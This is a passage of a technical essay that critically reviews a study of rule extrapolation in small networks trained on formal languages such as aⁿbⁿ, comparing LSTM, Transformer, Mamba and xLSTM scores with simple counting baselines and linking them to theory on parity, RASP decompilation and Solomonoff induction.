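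In ordinary text, a strange prompt usually has a tiny probability under the training distribution rather than none, so what the model does after the prompt affects the loss only in proportion to that probability. Suppose the prompt occurs once in a million sequences and has a single correct completion, to which the model gives a probability of 1%. The model would almost always complete the prompt wrongly, but this would add only 4.6 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.01) divided by a million to its test loss. The loss does rule out giving the correct completion a probability of zero, because it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, but greedy decoding gives a wrong answer long before the probability gets that low.

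Reizinger and colleagues cover this case with an approximate version of their claim, called ε-non-identifiability. Two models can differ in how well they fit the data, by a KL divergence of at most ε, and still differ in the property of interest. They proved a result of this kind for in-context learning, a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt, but not for rule extrapolation, where the exact zeros of aⁿbⁿ made it unnecessary. Such a proof shows only that a nearly perfect model without the ability exists, not how likely training is to produce one.

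A small divergence doesn't guarantee similar internal workings either. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a family of models that includes next-token predictors, models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still represent their inputs in dissimilar ways. They also constructed a different measure of distance between distributions, for which closeness does imply similar representations, so the conclusion depends on how one measures the fit.

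Finite data make the problem worse in ordinary text, though not in aⁿbⁿ, where the training set contains every string up to the maximum length. A sample of a thousand cases misses a one-in-a-thousand event about 37% of the time, and the best fit to a sample that misses it gives the event a probability of zero. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the KL divergence from the true distribution can be infinite even when the model is otherwise almost right.

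They also found that loss can be a misleading measure even on prompts that the training data cover. In a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept falling during training while the models sometimes became less likely to produce a correct answer within a fixed number of attempts. Coverage, which depends on how often the model gives a response from the data far less probability than it should, was a better predictor of success. Chen and colleagues proved that next-token training tends to improve coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss. This is a bias of the training objective, but it only concerns responses that the data distribution can produce, so it doesn't favour any completion of `bbaab`.

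## How well do small networks extrapolate the rules of formal languages?

The training data don't determine how networks will complete these prompts, so finding out requires training networks and testing them. The six-language study by Mészáros and colleagues is the broadest such test so far. The LSTM, Transformer, Mamba and xLSTM had average scores between 7% and 100% on OOD prompts, and no architecture scored highest on every language. But several of these scores are less informative than they look, because a simple procedure much weaker than R1 would complete many of the same prompts correctly.

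### The languages and the prompts

Two rules define each language. The OOD prompts break R2, while R1 is still within reach.

| Language | Class | Kept rule (R1) | Broken rule (R2) | Training strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bα | regular | even number of a's | starts with b | 15,000 |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | regular | even number of a's | b's before a's | 15,000 |
| aⁿbⁿ | context-free | as many a's as b's | a's before b's | 128 |
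| Nested brackets | context-free | square brackets paired and nested | parentheses paired and nested | 512 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | context-sensitive | as many a's as b's as c's | a's before b's before c's | 85 |
| Paired brackets | context-sensitive | square brackets paired | parentheses paired | not given |

In bα, α is any string of a's and b's with an even number of a's. The two bracket languages use parentheses and square brackets. In the nested one, each pair must close before the pair around it, so `([])` belongs to the language and `([)]` does not. Both strings belong to the paired one, which only requires every opening symbol to have a closing partner.

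Training strings were at most 256 symbols long. The 128 training strings for aⁿbⁿ and the 85 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ include every possible string up to that length, so a network could in principle complete every ordinary prompt correctly by memorising them. The 15,000 training strings for bα are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

Mészáros and colleagues built prompts differently for different languages, and this matters a lot. For bα and aⁿbⁿ, they used all 256 strings of eight letters. Half of these start with a and are therefore out of distribution (OOD) for bα, while 251 are OOD for aⁿbⁿ. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, they used all 243 strings of five letters, of which only `aaaaa`, `aaaab`, `aaabb` and `aabbc` can begin a string in the language.

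Each OOD prompt for bⁿa²ᵐ is an ordinary eight-letter beginning with one a added in front. There are only eight such beginnings, from `baaaaaaa` to `bbbbbbbb`, so there are only eight OOD prompts. For the bracket languages, each prompt is a six-symbol string that obeys both rules, with `([` added in front for an ordinary prompt or `)[` for an OOD one.

All five kinds of model were small. The Transformer had seven layers with five attention heads each, and the LSTM had five layers. The published dimensions imply roughly 150,000 weights for each of these two models, so neither had an advantage in size. Training lasted up to 50,000 passes through the data, and the paper gives averages over five random seeds.

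### Scores on OOD prompts

The table shows how often the whole string obeyed R1 after an OOD prompt, as a mean and standard deviation across runs.

| Language | Chance | Linear | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer | xLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bα | 0.500 | 0.500 ± 0.000 | 0.862 ± 0.143 | 0.591 ± 0.063 | 0.445 ± 0.461 | 0.679 ± 0.183 |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | 0.500 | 0.513 ± 0.045 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.959 ± 0.076 | 0.067 ± 0.214 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
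| aⁿbⁿ | 0.154 | 0.275 ± 0.000 | 0.376 ± 0.209 | 0.296 ± 0.043 | 0.657 ± 0.162 | 0.438 ± 0.252 |
| Nested brackets | 0.127 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.543 ± 0.282 | 0.644 ± 0.164 | 0.980 ± 0.090 | 0.689 ± 0.164 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.003 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.068 ± 0.036 | 0.099 ± 0.010 | 0.187 ± 0.085 | 0.116 ± 0.058 |
| Paired brackets | 0.127 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.684 ± 0.159 | 0.980 ± 0.045 | 0.767 ± 0.158 |

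The Transformer had the highest mean on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and nested brackets, and was two points behind the LSTM on paired brackets. On the regular languages, the simplest class in Chomsky's hierarchy, the LSTM did best (tied with the xLSTM on bⁿa²ᵐ) and the Transformer scored below chance. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that no single architecture is best for rule extrapolation and that the choice should depend on the task.

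I would not count the Transformer's results on the regular languages as failures to extrapolate, because it did badly on ordinary prompts too. Its completions of ordinary prompts obeyed R1 15.8% of the time for bⁿa²ᵐ and 39.3% of the time for bα, below the chance rates of 47.3% and 50%, though its test loss was about as low as the LSTM's. Both languages require tracking whether a count is odd or even, which is known to be difficult for Transformers.

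On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, by contrast, all four networks completed the ordinary prompts perfectly but satisfied R1 on only 7% to 19% of the OOD prompts. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that these scores are lower than on aⁿbⁿ because R1 is harder, requiring three counts to match instead of two.

Chance level is the score of a model that picks every next token with equal probability. For aⁿbⁿ, choosing a, b or the end-of-sequence token with probability one third each gives the published 15.4%. This baseline is weak because such a model adds two letters on average, which often unbalances a prompt that was already balanced. It therefore scores lower than a model that adds nothing.

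### What simple procedures would score on aⁿbⁿ

Better baselines follow from the published design by counting. These are calculations, and Mészáros and colleagues don't report them.

The 251 OOD prompts consist of 69 that are already balanced, 89 with too many a's and 93 with too many b's.

A model that ends every sequence immediately scores 27.5%, all of it from prompts that are already balanced. The linear model scored exactly this in every run, and Mészáros and colleagues confirm that it produced only the end-of-sequence token. Mamba's mean of 29.6% amounts to about five more prompts completed correctly. Mamba therefore shows almost no rule extrapolation on this language, although its score is nearly twice the chance level.

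Program A, the counter from the previous section that only adds b's, scores 62.9% (69 + 89 = 158 prompts). The Transformer averages 65.7%, or about 165 prompts, only seven more.

Such a counter counts correctly on prompts like `abaa`, whose letters come in an order that never occurs in training. But adding b's until there are as many b's as a's is the same procedure that finishes a training string. A network that had learned R1 as a separate rule would also add a's when there are too few, and only the 93 prompts with too many b's test this.

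The published scores don't separate these 93 prompts from the rest. The R2 scores don't help either, because any program that adds only a's, only b's, or nothing would also score 100% on R2 in the completion, as all four networks did.

A score above 62.9% wouldn't settle the question, because only finished completions count. Suppose a counter adds b's until the two counts are exactly equal. If a prompt has too many b's, the counter keeps going until it reaches the 300-token limit, and the score leaves that prompt out. It completes the other 158 prompts correctly, so its reported accuracy would be 100% even though it never adds an a. A counter that stops as soon as the a's no longer outnumber the b's behaves identically on ordinary prompts but would score 62.9%.

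Reizinger and colleagues used the same scoring to avoid penalising correct strings that are longer than the limit. But a model can fail on an OOD prompt by never ending the string, so each OOD score would need to be reported with the share of completions that finished.

The spread of scores suggests that some Transformers did more than add b's. The five runs had a mean of 65.7% and a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so at least one must have scored above 70%. That network either added a's to some prompts or left enough of the 93 prompts unfinished to raise its score.

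For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, a model that stops at once scores zero, because five letters can't contain equal numbers of three kinds. A model that counts letters but keeps to the training order would never add an a to an OOD prompt. It would add b's and then c's if the prompt has no c, and only c's otherwise. It would succeed on the 13 OOD prompts with no c and more a's than b's, and on the 29 with two a's, two b's and one c. That is 42 of the 239 OOD prompts, or 17.6%. The Transformer's mean was 18.7%.

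On both languages, the Transformer's average is within three points of a counter that continues in the training order. With spreads this large, the match could be a coincidence, and other mixtures of right and wrong completions give the same totals. Still, the match makes the Transformer's scores less impressive. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ it scored about 60 times the chance level, but the counter, which doesn't represent R1 separately, would have scored almost as much.

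### One stray symbol in front

Among the harder languages, the models scored highest on brackets, where the Transformer reached 98% twice. The design of the prompts makes such scores easier to reach than they seem.

Without its first symbol, the OOD prompt `)[()[]()` is the beginning of an ordinary string, and a single `]` completes it. The same is true of every OOD prompt in both bracket languages, because the six symbols after `)[` always match up among themselves. A network can therefore pass by ignoring the stray parenthesis and continuing as usual. A program that always added one `]` and stopped, whatever the prompt, would score 100%. It would also pass the lenient check on R2, because for these languages that check covers everything after the stray parenthesis.

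An ordinary prompt beginning with `([` needs two closing symbols. In the nested language they must come in the right order, which the Transformer managed about 97% of the time. The networks' OOD scores mostly follow their scores on ordinary prompts. In the nested language, R1 accuracy went from 97.4% on ordinary prompts to 98.0% on OOD prompts for the Transformer, from 69.7% to 64.4% for Mamba, and from 70.6% to 68.9% for the xLSTM. Only the LSTM's accuracy changed much, falling from 96.1% to 54.3%. Oddly, the stray parenthesis did not lower the LSTM's accuracy in the paired language, where it scored 98.1% on ordinary prompts and 100% on OOD prompts.

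Ignoring the parenthesis is correct, because R1 is only about square brackets. A network with a separate rule for square brackets would ignore it, but so would one that tracks both kinds of bracket together and ignores any closing symbol that has no partner. These prompts can't distinguish the two, so I think 98% here is weaker evidence of a separate rule than it appears.

Ignoring the first symbol in the same way would make a network fail in the regular languages. Every OOD prompt for bⁿa²ᵐ is also an ordinary beginning with one symbol added in front, but here that symbol is an a, and R1 requires an even number of a's. A network that ignored it would make the number of remaining a's even and the total odd, so it would fail on all eight prompts. In bα, every training string starts with b, so training doesn't penalise a network for leaving the first letter out of its count of a's. Leaving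 it out on the OOD prompts would again make the network wrong every time.

The LSTM's scores of 86.2% and 100% show that it usually counted the misplaced a. A model that always stopped at once would score 50% on both languages. I think these are among the more convincing passes in the study, although the result for bⁿa²ᵐ comes from eight prompts.

### How firm are the numbers?

Mészáros and colleagues report the lowest test loss and the highest value of each rule accuracy, rather than taking every figure from the same point in training, because small variations in the loss could come with large differences in accuracy. This is defensible if the question is what an architecture can do. But it makes the scores optimistic, and the R1 and R2 figures for one network may come from different points in training.

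The problem is worst when there are few prompts. A model guessing at random on the eight prompts for bⁿa²ᵐ would get all of them right about once in 256 attempts, so the best result from many checks during a long training run can look much better than the typical one. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the LSTM's perfect score in every run, but Mamba's 95.9% is more suspect.

A comparison with the 20 Transformers that Reizinger and colleagues trained in the ordinary way suggests how much such choices can matter. Those networks had a mean R1 accuracy of 43.7% on the same eight-letter prompts, and even the best of them scored below the later study's average of 65.7%. The later networks had seven layers instead of five, and the later paper reports the largest values. Both differences may have contributed to the gap, and neither paper separates their effects.

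Results also vary widely between seeds. On aⁿbⁿ, the Transformer leads the xLSTM by 22 points, but with five runs each this is only about 1.6 standard errors, so a few more runs could remove the lead. Its lead over Mamba is almost five standard errors and looks secure. On bα, the Transformer's mean is 44.5% with a standard deviation of 46 points. Some runs did very well and others got almost everything wrong, so the mean doesn't describe any of them.

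Some figures also imply that there were more than the stated five runs. On ordinary prompts for bⁿa²ᵐ, the xLSTM's accuracy of 0.833 ± 0.408 is exactly what five perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The Transformer's 0.182 ± 0.405 for R2 fits two perfect runs and nine complete failures. These run counts are inferred from the arithmetic, but they agree with the impression that a Transformer either learns to complete the strings of the regular languages or fails to learn it at all.

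The R2 scores for bⁿa²ᵐ are hard to interpret for a different reason. The check seems to treat an empty completion differently in this language than in aⁿbⁿ. The linear model stops at once on bⁿa²ᵐ prompts and scores zero on R2 in the completion, but stopping at once scores 100% on aⁿbⁿ. The LSTM also scores zero on this measure, despite scoring 100% on R1. Its zero may have a similar cause, so it is not strong evidence that the LSTM ignored the order of the letters.

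The decoding method has a bigger effect on the conclusions. When Mészáros and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with random sampling, the LSTM appeared to do best overall, and the Transformer lost its advantage on the harder languages. This comparison covered five languages and left out paired brackets and the xLSTM.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however small the margin. If a Transformer gives the right token a probability of 51% and the wrong one 49%, greedy decoding gets it right every time, while sampling gets it right about half the time and has many chances to go wrong in a long completion. This could explain the reversal if the Transformer more often gave the right token only a slightly higher probability, though the paper doesn't test this. Either way, the claim that the Transformer extrapolates best on aⁿbⁿ applies to its most probable completions. As a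 next step, Mészáros and colleagues suggest varying the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens.

The ranking was more stable under changes to training. They tried two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) and three learning rates (the size of each adjustment), again on five languages and without the xLSTM. With the best settings for each architecture, the LSTM remained ahead on the regular languages and the Transformer on the others. Changing the Transformer's number of layers and attention heads made no meaningful difference on the regular languages, and the original seven layers and five heads remained the best choice.

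These checks make it unlikely that one unlucky setting explains the split between regular and other languages. But Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive, and that other kinds of attention or positional encoding might change the results. None of the checks tested the choice of prompts, which the results on the bracket languages suggest matters at least as much.

### Fourteen people try the same task

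Mészáros and colleagues also gave 14 people an online questionnaire to see how they complete such prompts. For each of two languages, bα and aⁿbⁿ, participants saw three example strings and then finished five OOD prompts "as you see fit". The researchers didn't mention rules in the instructions, and told participants to leave the answer empty if they thought a sequence was already complete. They later removed invalid answers, such as those with characters other than the permitted letters.

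| Language | People, R1 | People, R2 on the completion | Best network on R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bα | 65.4% | 60.5% | LSTM, 86.2% |
| aⁿbⁿ | 41.5% | 62.3% | Transformer, 65.7% |

People did better than the chance levels of 50% and 15.4% but worse than the best network on each language. On aⁿbⁿ, the symbols they added followed the order rule more often than they made the counts equal, so people did not automatically treat equal counts as the rule to keep.

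However, their prompts differed from the networks'. Their prompts for bα were `aba`, `abba`, `abaaba`, `abab` and `aaba`. Four of these already have an even number of a's, so someone who left every answer blank would have scored 80% on R1, well above the actual 65.4%. Leaving every answer blank on the networks' prompts for bα would score 50%.

Participants also saw only three examples. The strings `baba`, `baa` and `babbaaa` all have an even number of a's, but they also all start with `ba` and end with a, so a participant could reasonably have continued one of those patterns instead. Mészáros and colleagues present the pilot as a source of intuition and draw no statistical conclusions from it. It does give some idea of how little agreement there is, even among people, about the natural way to continue a broken pattern.

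### Since 2024

The study, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Modeling* by Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, appeared as a spotlight poster at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. No independent replication seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026, although the code is public and the experiments need little computing. The group's 334 runs on aⁿbⁿ over the whole project took about 300 GPU hours, less than an hour per run.

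The group's later descriptions sometimes overstate the results. Neptune's *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization [Paper Reflection]* (2025), a February 2025 commentary on a software company's blog, reports that in the aⁿbⁿ experiment "most models" still obey the counting rule after a prompt breaks the order rule. In the published results, only the Transformer did so on more than half of the prompts. The commentary also says that Transformers learn aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ equally well, which is true for ordinary prompts but not for OOD ones, where the scores are 65.7% and 18.7%.

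The main extension is the chess study by Mészáros and colleagues. Huszár's working note, *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language*, proposes running the test on short computer programs but contains no results.

In the closest later work on formal languages, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained networks to accept or reject sequences of brackets instead of completing them. A network could follow one of two rules, either that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets are also correctly nested. Only strings such as `))((`, which have equal numbers in the wrong order, could show which rule a network was following.

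*Patterning* (2026) reuses this setting and reports that separately trained networks fall into two distinct groups, one for each rule. The size of the groups depends on the architecture, the regularisation (constraints on the weights during training) and the random starting weights. Giving a yes-or-no answer about a whole string is a different task from completing a prompt, so this is not a replication. But if networks trained on aⁿbⁿ also fall into groups, the mean of 65.7% could be an average over some networks that balance nearly every prompt and others that only add b's. Publishing each run's completions for the 93 prompts with too many b's would show whether the networks split this way.

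## Why do Transformers and recurrent networks succeed on different languages?

The LSTM did best on the two regular languages, while the Transformer led on most of the others. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that parity (whether a number is odd or even) explains this difference, because both regular languages require an even number of a's. The kept rule of aⁿbⁿ also concerns the number of a's, but a network can check it with a very different computation.

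### Two states or one average

A machine with two states can track whether a string has an even or odd number of a's. It starts in the even state, switches at each a and ignores each b. On the prompt `aabab`, its states are odd, even, even, odd, odd. It ends in the odd state, so the string needs another a. An LSTM updates its memory after each letter, so it only has to learn this one update and repeat it.

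A Transformer processes all the positions in a prompt at once, in a fixed number of layers. Attention gives each position a weighted average of information from the positions it can see. If the weights are equal, this is an ordinary average, which makes it easy to check whether a prompt has as many a's as b's. If each a counts as +1 and each b as −1, the average for `bbaab` is −0.2, so there are too many b's and the model should add an a. The average for `bbaaba` is 0, so the model should stop. The order of the letters doesn't affect the average.

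Parity is much harder to read from an average than whether two counts are equal. In a string of 256 letters, the share of a's can take 257 values. The counts are equal only when the share is one half, but the parity changes from each value to the next.

This contrast doesn't explain all the scores. The LSTM completed every ordinary aⁿbⁿ prompt correctly, so it could do the counting that training required. Mamba also carries a state from token to token, but it obeyed the parity rule on only 63.4% of ordinary prompts for bα, so having a state is evidently not enough to learn parity reliably.

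### Why one letter matters so much

The theory of why parity is hard uses sensitivity, the number of letters in a string that would each change the answer if swapped for the other letter. Swapping any letter changes the parity of the a's, so the sensitivity of parity always equals the length of the string. For equal counts, sensitivity is zero unless the string is balanced or one swap away from balance. Averaged over all strings of 256 letters, sensitivity is about 26 for equal counts and 256 for parity.

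Researchers first studied whether a Transformer could compute parity at all. In 2020, Hahn proved that a simplified Transformer, in which each attention head attends to a single position, could not. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer Transformer with ordinary attention that could, but its positional encoding depended on the length of the whole input, which is unknown in advance when a model generates text. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that one layer is never enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer Transformer grows only slightly faster than the square root of the input length. They also constructed a four-layer Transformer that computes parity without the unrealistic assumptions of earlier constructions.

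The Transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained had seven layers, so a lack of depth doesn't explain its failure. It more likely failed because the right weights are hard to find. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that on long inputs, small changes to the weights for a highly sensitive function usually produce a much less sensitive one. The loss therefore rises steeply around such a solution. In their experiments, it became steeper as inputs grew longer for parity but not for majority (whether a string has more 1s than 0s). This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that training tends towards flatter solutions.

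The most recent theory measures how much of the space of possible weights computes each function. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proved that, with probability 1, a Transformer with random weights has some strings at every sufficiently large length for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged (sensitivity zero). Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it at all lengths have zero volume and random initialisation will almost surely miss them. Majority has exponentially many, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. In the paper's experiments, trained Transformers learned majority reliably but failed on parity.

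The theorem explains less about the formal-language results than this suggests, for three reasons:

- It applies only to sufficiently long inputs. It also excludes the function that depends only on the first symbol, like the rule "starts with b", yet Transformers learn that function at moderate lengths.
- It assumes an idealised form of layer normalisation, the step that rescales the vector at each position. Real networks add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, Kövér and colleagues show that a Transformer cannot recognise any non-constant function at all lengths with a fixed margin of confidence, so majority fails too.
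- For a network of L layers, the proof needs vectors with more than 2L + 1 components. Seven layers would require at least 16 components, and the Transformer of Mészáros and colleagues had ten.

The experiments on trained networks are therefore more relevant here than the theorem.

### Turning trained Transformers back into programs

RASP, a programming language from 2021, is built from the Transformer's operations. A program can select earlier positions, average information over them, and transform the result at each position separately. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou and colleagues defined a restricted version, RASP-L, and proposed the conjecture linking short RASP-L programs to success on longer strings. They also observed that Transformers struggle with parity and addition, the evidence Mészáros and colleagues cite. But the conjecture concerns inputs longer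 than those in training, whereas the Transformers trained on the regular languages failed on ordinary prompts of eight letters, despite having seen strings of up to 256.

The conjecture also left open whether trained networks contain such programs. In February 2026, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tested this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* by converting small trained Transformers into code.

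Their method first rewrites the network as a program in a variant called D-RASP. The rewriting is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation without changing the outputs. The resulting program can be very long. A network with four layers and four heads per layer that finds the most frequent letter in a string became 16,201,616 lines. The method then replaces parts of the program with constants where doing so barely changes the network's predictions, and swaps learned matrices for simple named operations where possible. This reduced the 16 million lines to three, which average the letters seen so far and output the most common one. Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

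The networks were trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. At least one network generalised to the longer inputs on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method recovered programs for all eight. No network generalised on the other three, which were parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. Networks generalised on 14 of the 17 formal languages, and the method recovered programs for nine of those 14.

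The table shows the results most relevant to the rules in this test. Each accuracy is the percentage of inputs on which every scored prediction was correct.

| Task | Up to 50 symbols | 51–100 | 101–150 | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | 93.9 | 67.5 | 63.2 | no |
| Even length and an even number of 1s | 98.9 | 70.5 | 21.6 | no |
| Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 68.1 | 9.5 | 2.3 | no |
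| Only a's, an even number of them | 100 | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Nested brackets, at most four deep | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | yes |
| a's, then b's, c's, d's and e's | 100 | 100 | 100 | yes |

The first task requires one yes-or-no answer per string, so guessing would score about 50%. The other tasks require the network to identify every permitted next symbol at every position, so 21.6% is far above chance.

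The bracket language gives the most direct support for the idea that Transformers count by averaging. The program averages over all positions with equal weights. With a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one, it allows the string to end only when there are as many a's as b's, and allows another b only when there are more a's. Read literally, this program would complete `bbaab` correctly, because it would allow only an a next. But a valid bracket string never has more b's than a's at any point, and Huang and colleagues used only valid strings for the formal languages, so they didn't check whether the network matches the program on such a prompt.

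Training on aⁿbⁿ leaves the same gap, because every correct prefix has a zero or positive average. A Transformer that uses the average could therefore handle the OOD prompts with at least as many a's as b's and behave arbitrarily on the other 93. That would fit its mean score, but Mészáros and colleagues did not examine their networks' internal computations.

### Shortcuts that depend on correct strings

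Other recovered programs are simpler than the rules people would write. For strings of a's with an even length, the program finds the start of the string and checks whether the current position is an even distance from it, instead of counting a's. This always works because the language has no other letters. With a single b in the string, the position would no longer match the number of a's, so the network solved a parity language without learning the parity of a's in general.

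The same trick would work on ordinary strings of bⁿa²ᵐ if the network measured the distance from the last b. It would fail on every OOD prompt, because the extra a at the front would make the total number of a's odd. So a Transformer could complete ordinary prompts perfectly and score zero on the OOD ones.

For the language with five blocks of letters, the program uses no attention, only a table of which symbols may follow the current one. The equivalent table for the order rule of aⁿbⁿ would allow a or b after an a, and b or the end of the string after a b. A network that always followed this table would pass the lenient check on R2, since it would never put an a after a b. But 64 of the 93 prompts with too many b's end in b, and on those the table would stop the network from adding the a's that R1 needs. The order rule can therefore interfere with the counting rule even in a network that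 counts correctly.

Networks can also use different programs for closely related languages. For brackets nested at most two deep, the recovered program gives a's and b's unequal weights and corrects for this later, but it is still accurate on strings of up to 150 symbols. Decompilation recovered no program for five of the 14 languages on which networks generalised, so a failed decompilation doesn't prove that the network hasn't learned the rule.

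### Unlearned rules and unextrapolated rules

A model can have a low OOD score because it never learned the rule, or because it follows the rule on ordinary prompts but stops following it when the prompt breaks another rule. Only the second is a failure of rule extrapolation, and the model's scores on ordinary prompts show which one occurred.

On bα, the Transformer did no better on ordinary prompts than on OOD ones, so its OOD score was low because it hadn't learned the rule. On aⁿbⁿ, the LSTM completed every ordinary prompt correctly but obeyed R1 on only 37.6% of the OOD prompts, so it failed to extrapolate. The two architectures therefore have different weaknesses, although both lead to low OOD scores.

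A fairer comparison would include only runs that had learned to complete ordinary prompts. The Transformer's scores on bα vary so widely that some runs probably learned parity, but the published averages don't show how those runs did on OOD prompts. The Transformer's average for bⁿa²ᵐ was nine points lower on OOD prompts than on ordinary ones. This could mean that a few successful runs relied on a shortcut like the distance from the last b, but such a small difference between averages is weak evidence.

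The test loss is barely higher when a network hasn't learned parity. Suppose all valid bα strings of a given length are equally likely. A model that hasn't learned parity but is otherwise perfect spreads its probability over twice as many strings as it should, which raises its loss by log 2, or about 0.69, per string. Averaged over 257 predictions, this is less than 0.003. The Transformer's loss on bα was 0.277 and the LSTM's was 0.276, with a standard deviation of at least 0.005 for each.

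This small penalty also provides only a weak training signal for parity. Huang and colleagues trained their networks to predict at every position whether the string could end there, which is a much stronger signal. They also used shorter training strings and kept the best of many configurations. Under those conditions, a Transformer reached 98.9% at training lengths on a language that requires an even number of 1s. The failure on the regular languages may therefore depend partly on the training setup. Architecture still matters, because the LSTM learned parity even from the weaker signal.

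### What the experiments tested

The split between regular and other languages persisted when the training settings and the Transformer's size changed, but Mészáros and colleagues offer parity only as a hypothesis to explain it. Both of their regular languages involve parity, so the results can't separate the effect of parity from the effect of being regular. Testing a regular language whose kept rule doesn't involve parity would help separate them.

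They also did not vary the positional encoding, which seems most likely to matter for the parity languages. The program for even-length strings of a's depends entirely on positions, while the one for brackets nested four deep doesn't use them. The decompilation study didn't vary the encoding either. All its networks used absolute positional encodings, which assign a vector to each position number.

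## In what order are rules learned, and what would an ideal learner do?

Mészáros and colleagues also followed three networks as they learned aⁿbⁿ, to see whether one rule came before the other, because final scores don't show how a network arrived at its solution. They then proposed a theory, in which simpler rules come first, of how an ideal learner would complete a rule-breaking prompt.

### Order first, then counts

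At regular intervals during training, the researchers calculated the probability that the network gave to each string of eight a's and b's followed by the end-of-sequence token. They grouped the 256 strings by the rules each obeys and tracked each group's share of the total probability. Only `aaaabbbb` obeys both rules. Another 69 strings obey only R1 (equal counts), 8 obey only R2 (a's before b's), and 178 obey neither.

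The Transformer started with roughly the same probability for every string. After 600 passes through the data it favoured strings that obey R2, and near the end of training, after 9,700 passes, every string except `aaaabbbb` had negligible probability. The LSTM initially gave little probability to strings that obey either rule. Its probability then shifted to strings that obey R2, and soon afterwards to `aaaabbbb`. Mamba gave the largest share of probability to strings that obey R2 before any training, and consistently favoured `aaaabbbb` after about 3,000 passes.

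Mamba's initial preference can't come from learning. It might only reflect a tendency to repeat a letter, since `aaaaaaaa` and `bbbbbbbb` both obey R2 and break R1. Each plot also shows only one seed, and results on this language vary a lot between seeds. Mészáros and colleagues describe no stage in any of the three runs when strings that obey only R1 were ahead, so the plots don't show a network learning equal counts as a separate rule.

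### A less ambitious explanation

Mészáros and colleagues argue that the Transformer learned R2 first because R2 is simpler, meaning that a shorter program can generate strings that obey it. They did not measure any program lengths. The size of the reward for learning each rule could also explain the order. The table shows how well some limited predictors could do on the 128 training strings, as calculated from the published design.

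| Predictor | Average loss per training string |
|---|---|
| Gives a, b and end-of-sequence equal probability | 143 |
| Uses only the difference between the two counts | 90 |
| Uses only the last letter | 10.3 |
| Predicts as well as possible | 4.85 |

Learning only which letters can follow which removes most of the loss, so we expect gradient descent to find this pattern early, however long the corresponding program is. The last-letter predictor also obeys R2, because it never puts an a after a b. Among the eight-letter strings, it gives 6/7 of the probability to strings that obey only R2 and 1/7 to `aaaabbbb`. This split looks much like the Transformer's intermediate stage.

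Later studies of other artificial languages suggest that the order of learning depends on the grammar. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained Transformers on randomly generated grammars with a vocabulary of size V. In dense grammars, where symbols have many likely expansions, the networks learned to predict a token from its immediate partner after a number of steps proportional to V, and to use the full context only after a number proportional to V³. In sparse grammars, they learned everything at once, after about √V steps. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), networks first treated all words in a broad category alike and only later distinguished subcategories. Changing the order of the categories in the sentence made no difference.

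Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) found no such stages in *Unraveling Syntax*. They divided context-free grammars into subgrammars, each of which generates one part of a string, and small Transformers learned these in parallel instead of mastering the simpler ones first. They also proved that a model's divergence from the true distribution is a sum of contributions from the subgrammars, so the loss doesn't impose an order. These findings count against a general law that networks learn the simplest piece first, but they don't contradict the result on aⁿbⁿ, because R1 and R2 are conditions on the whole string rather than parts of it.

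### Simplicity as program length

The ideal learner needs a definition of "simple" that applies to any rule. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on some fixed universal computer. A thousand a's followed by a thousand b's has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. For a typical random string of the same length, no program that prints it is much shorter than the string. The complexity of a probability distribution is likewise the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities.

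In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used this idea to define a universal method of prediction. It starts with every explanation of the data that a computer could express, where an explanation is a way of assigning probabilities to sequences. An explanation pᵢ gets a prior weight of 2^(−K(pᵢ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The predicted probability of a sequence x is the weighted sum

p_S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−K(pᵢ)) pᵢ(x)

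As the sequence grows, explanations that predicted it badly lose weight and those that predicted it well gain weight, following Bayes' rule.

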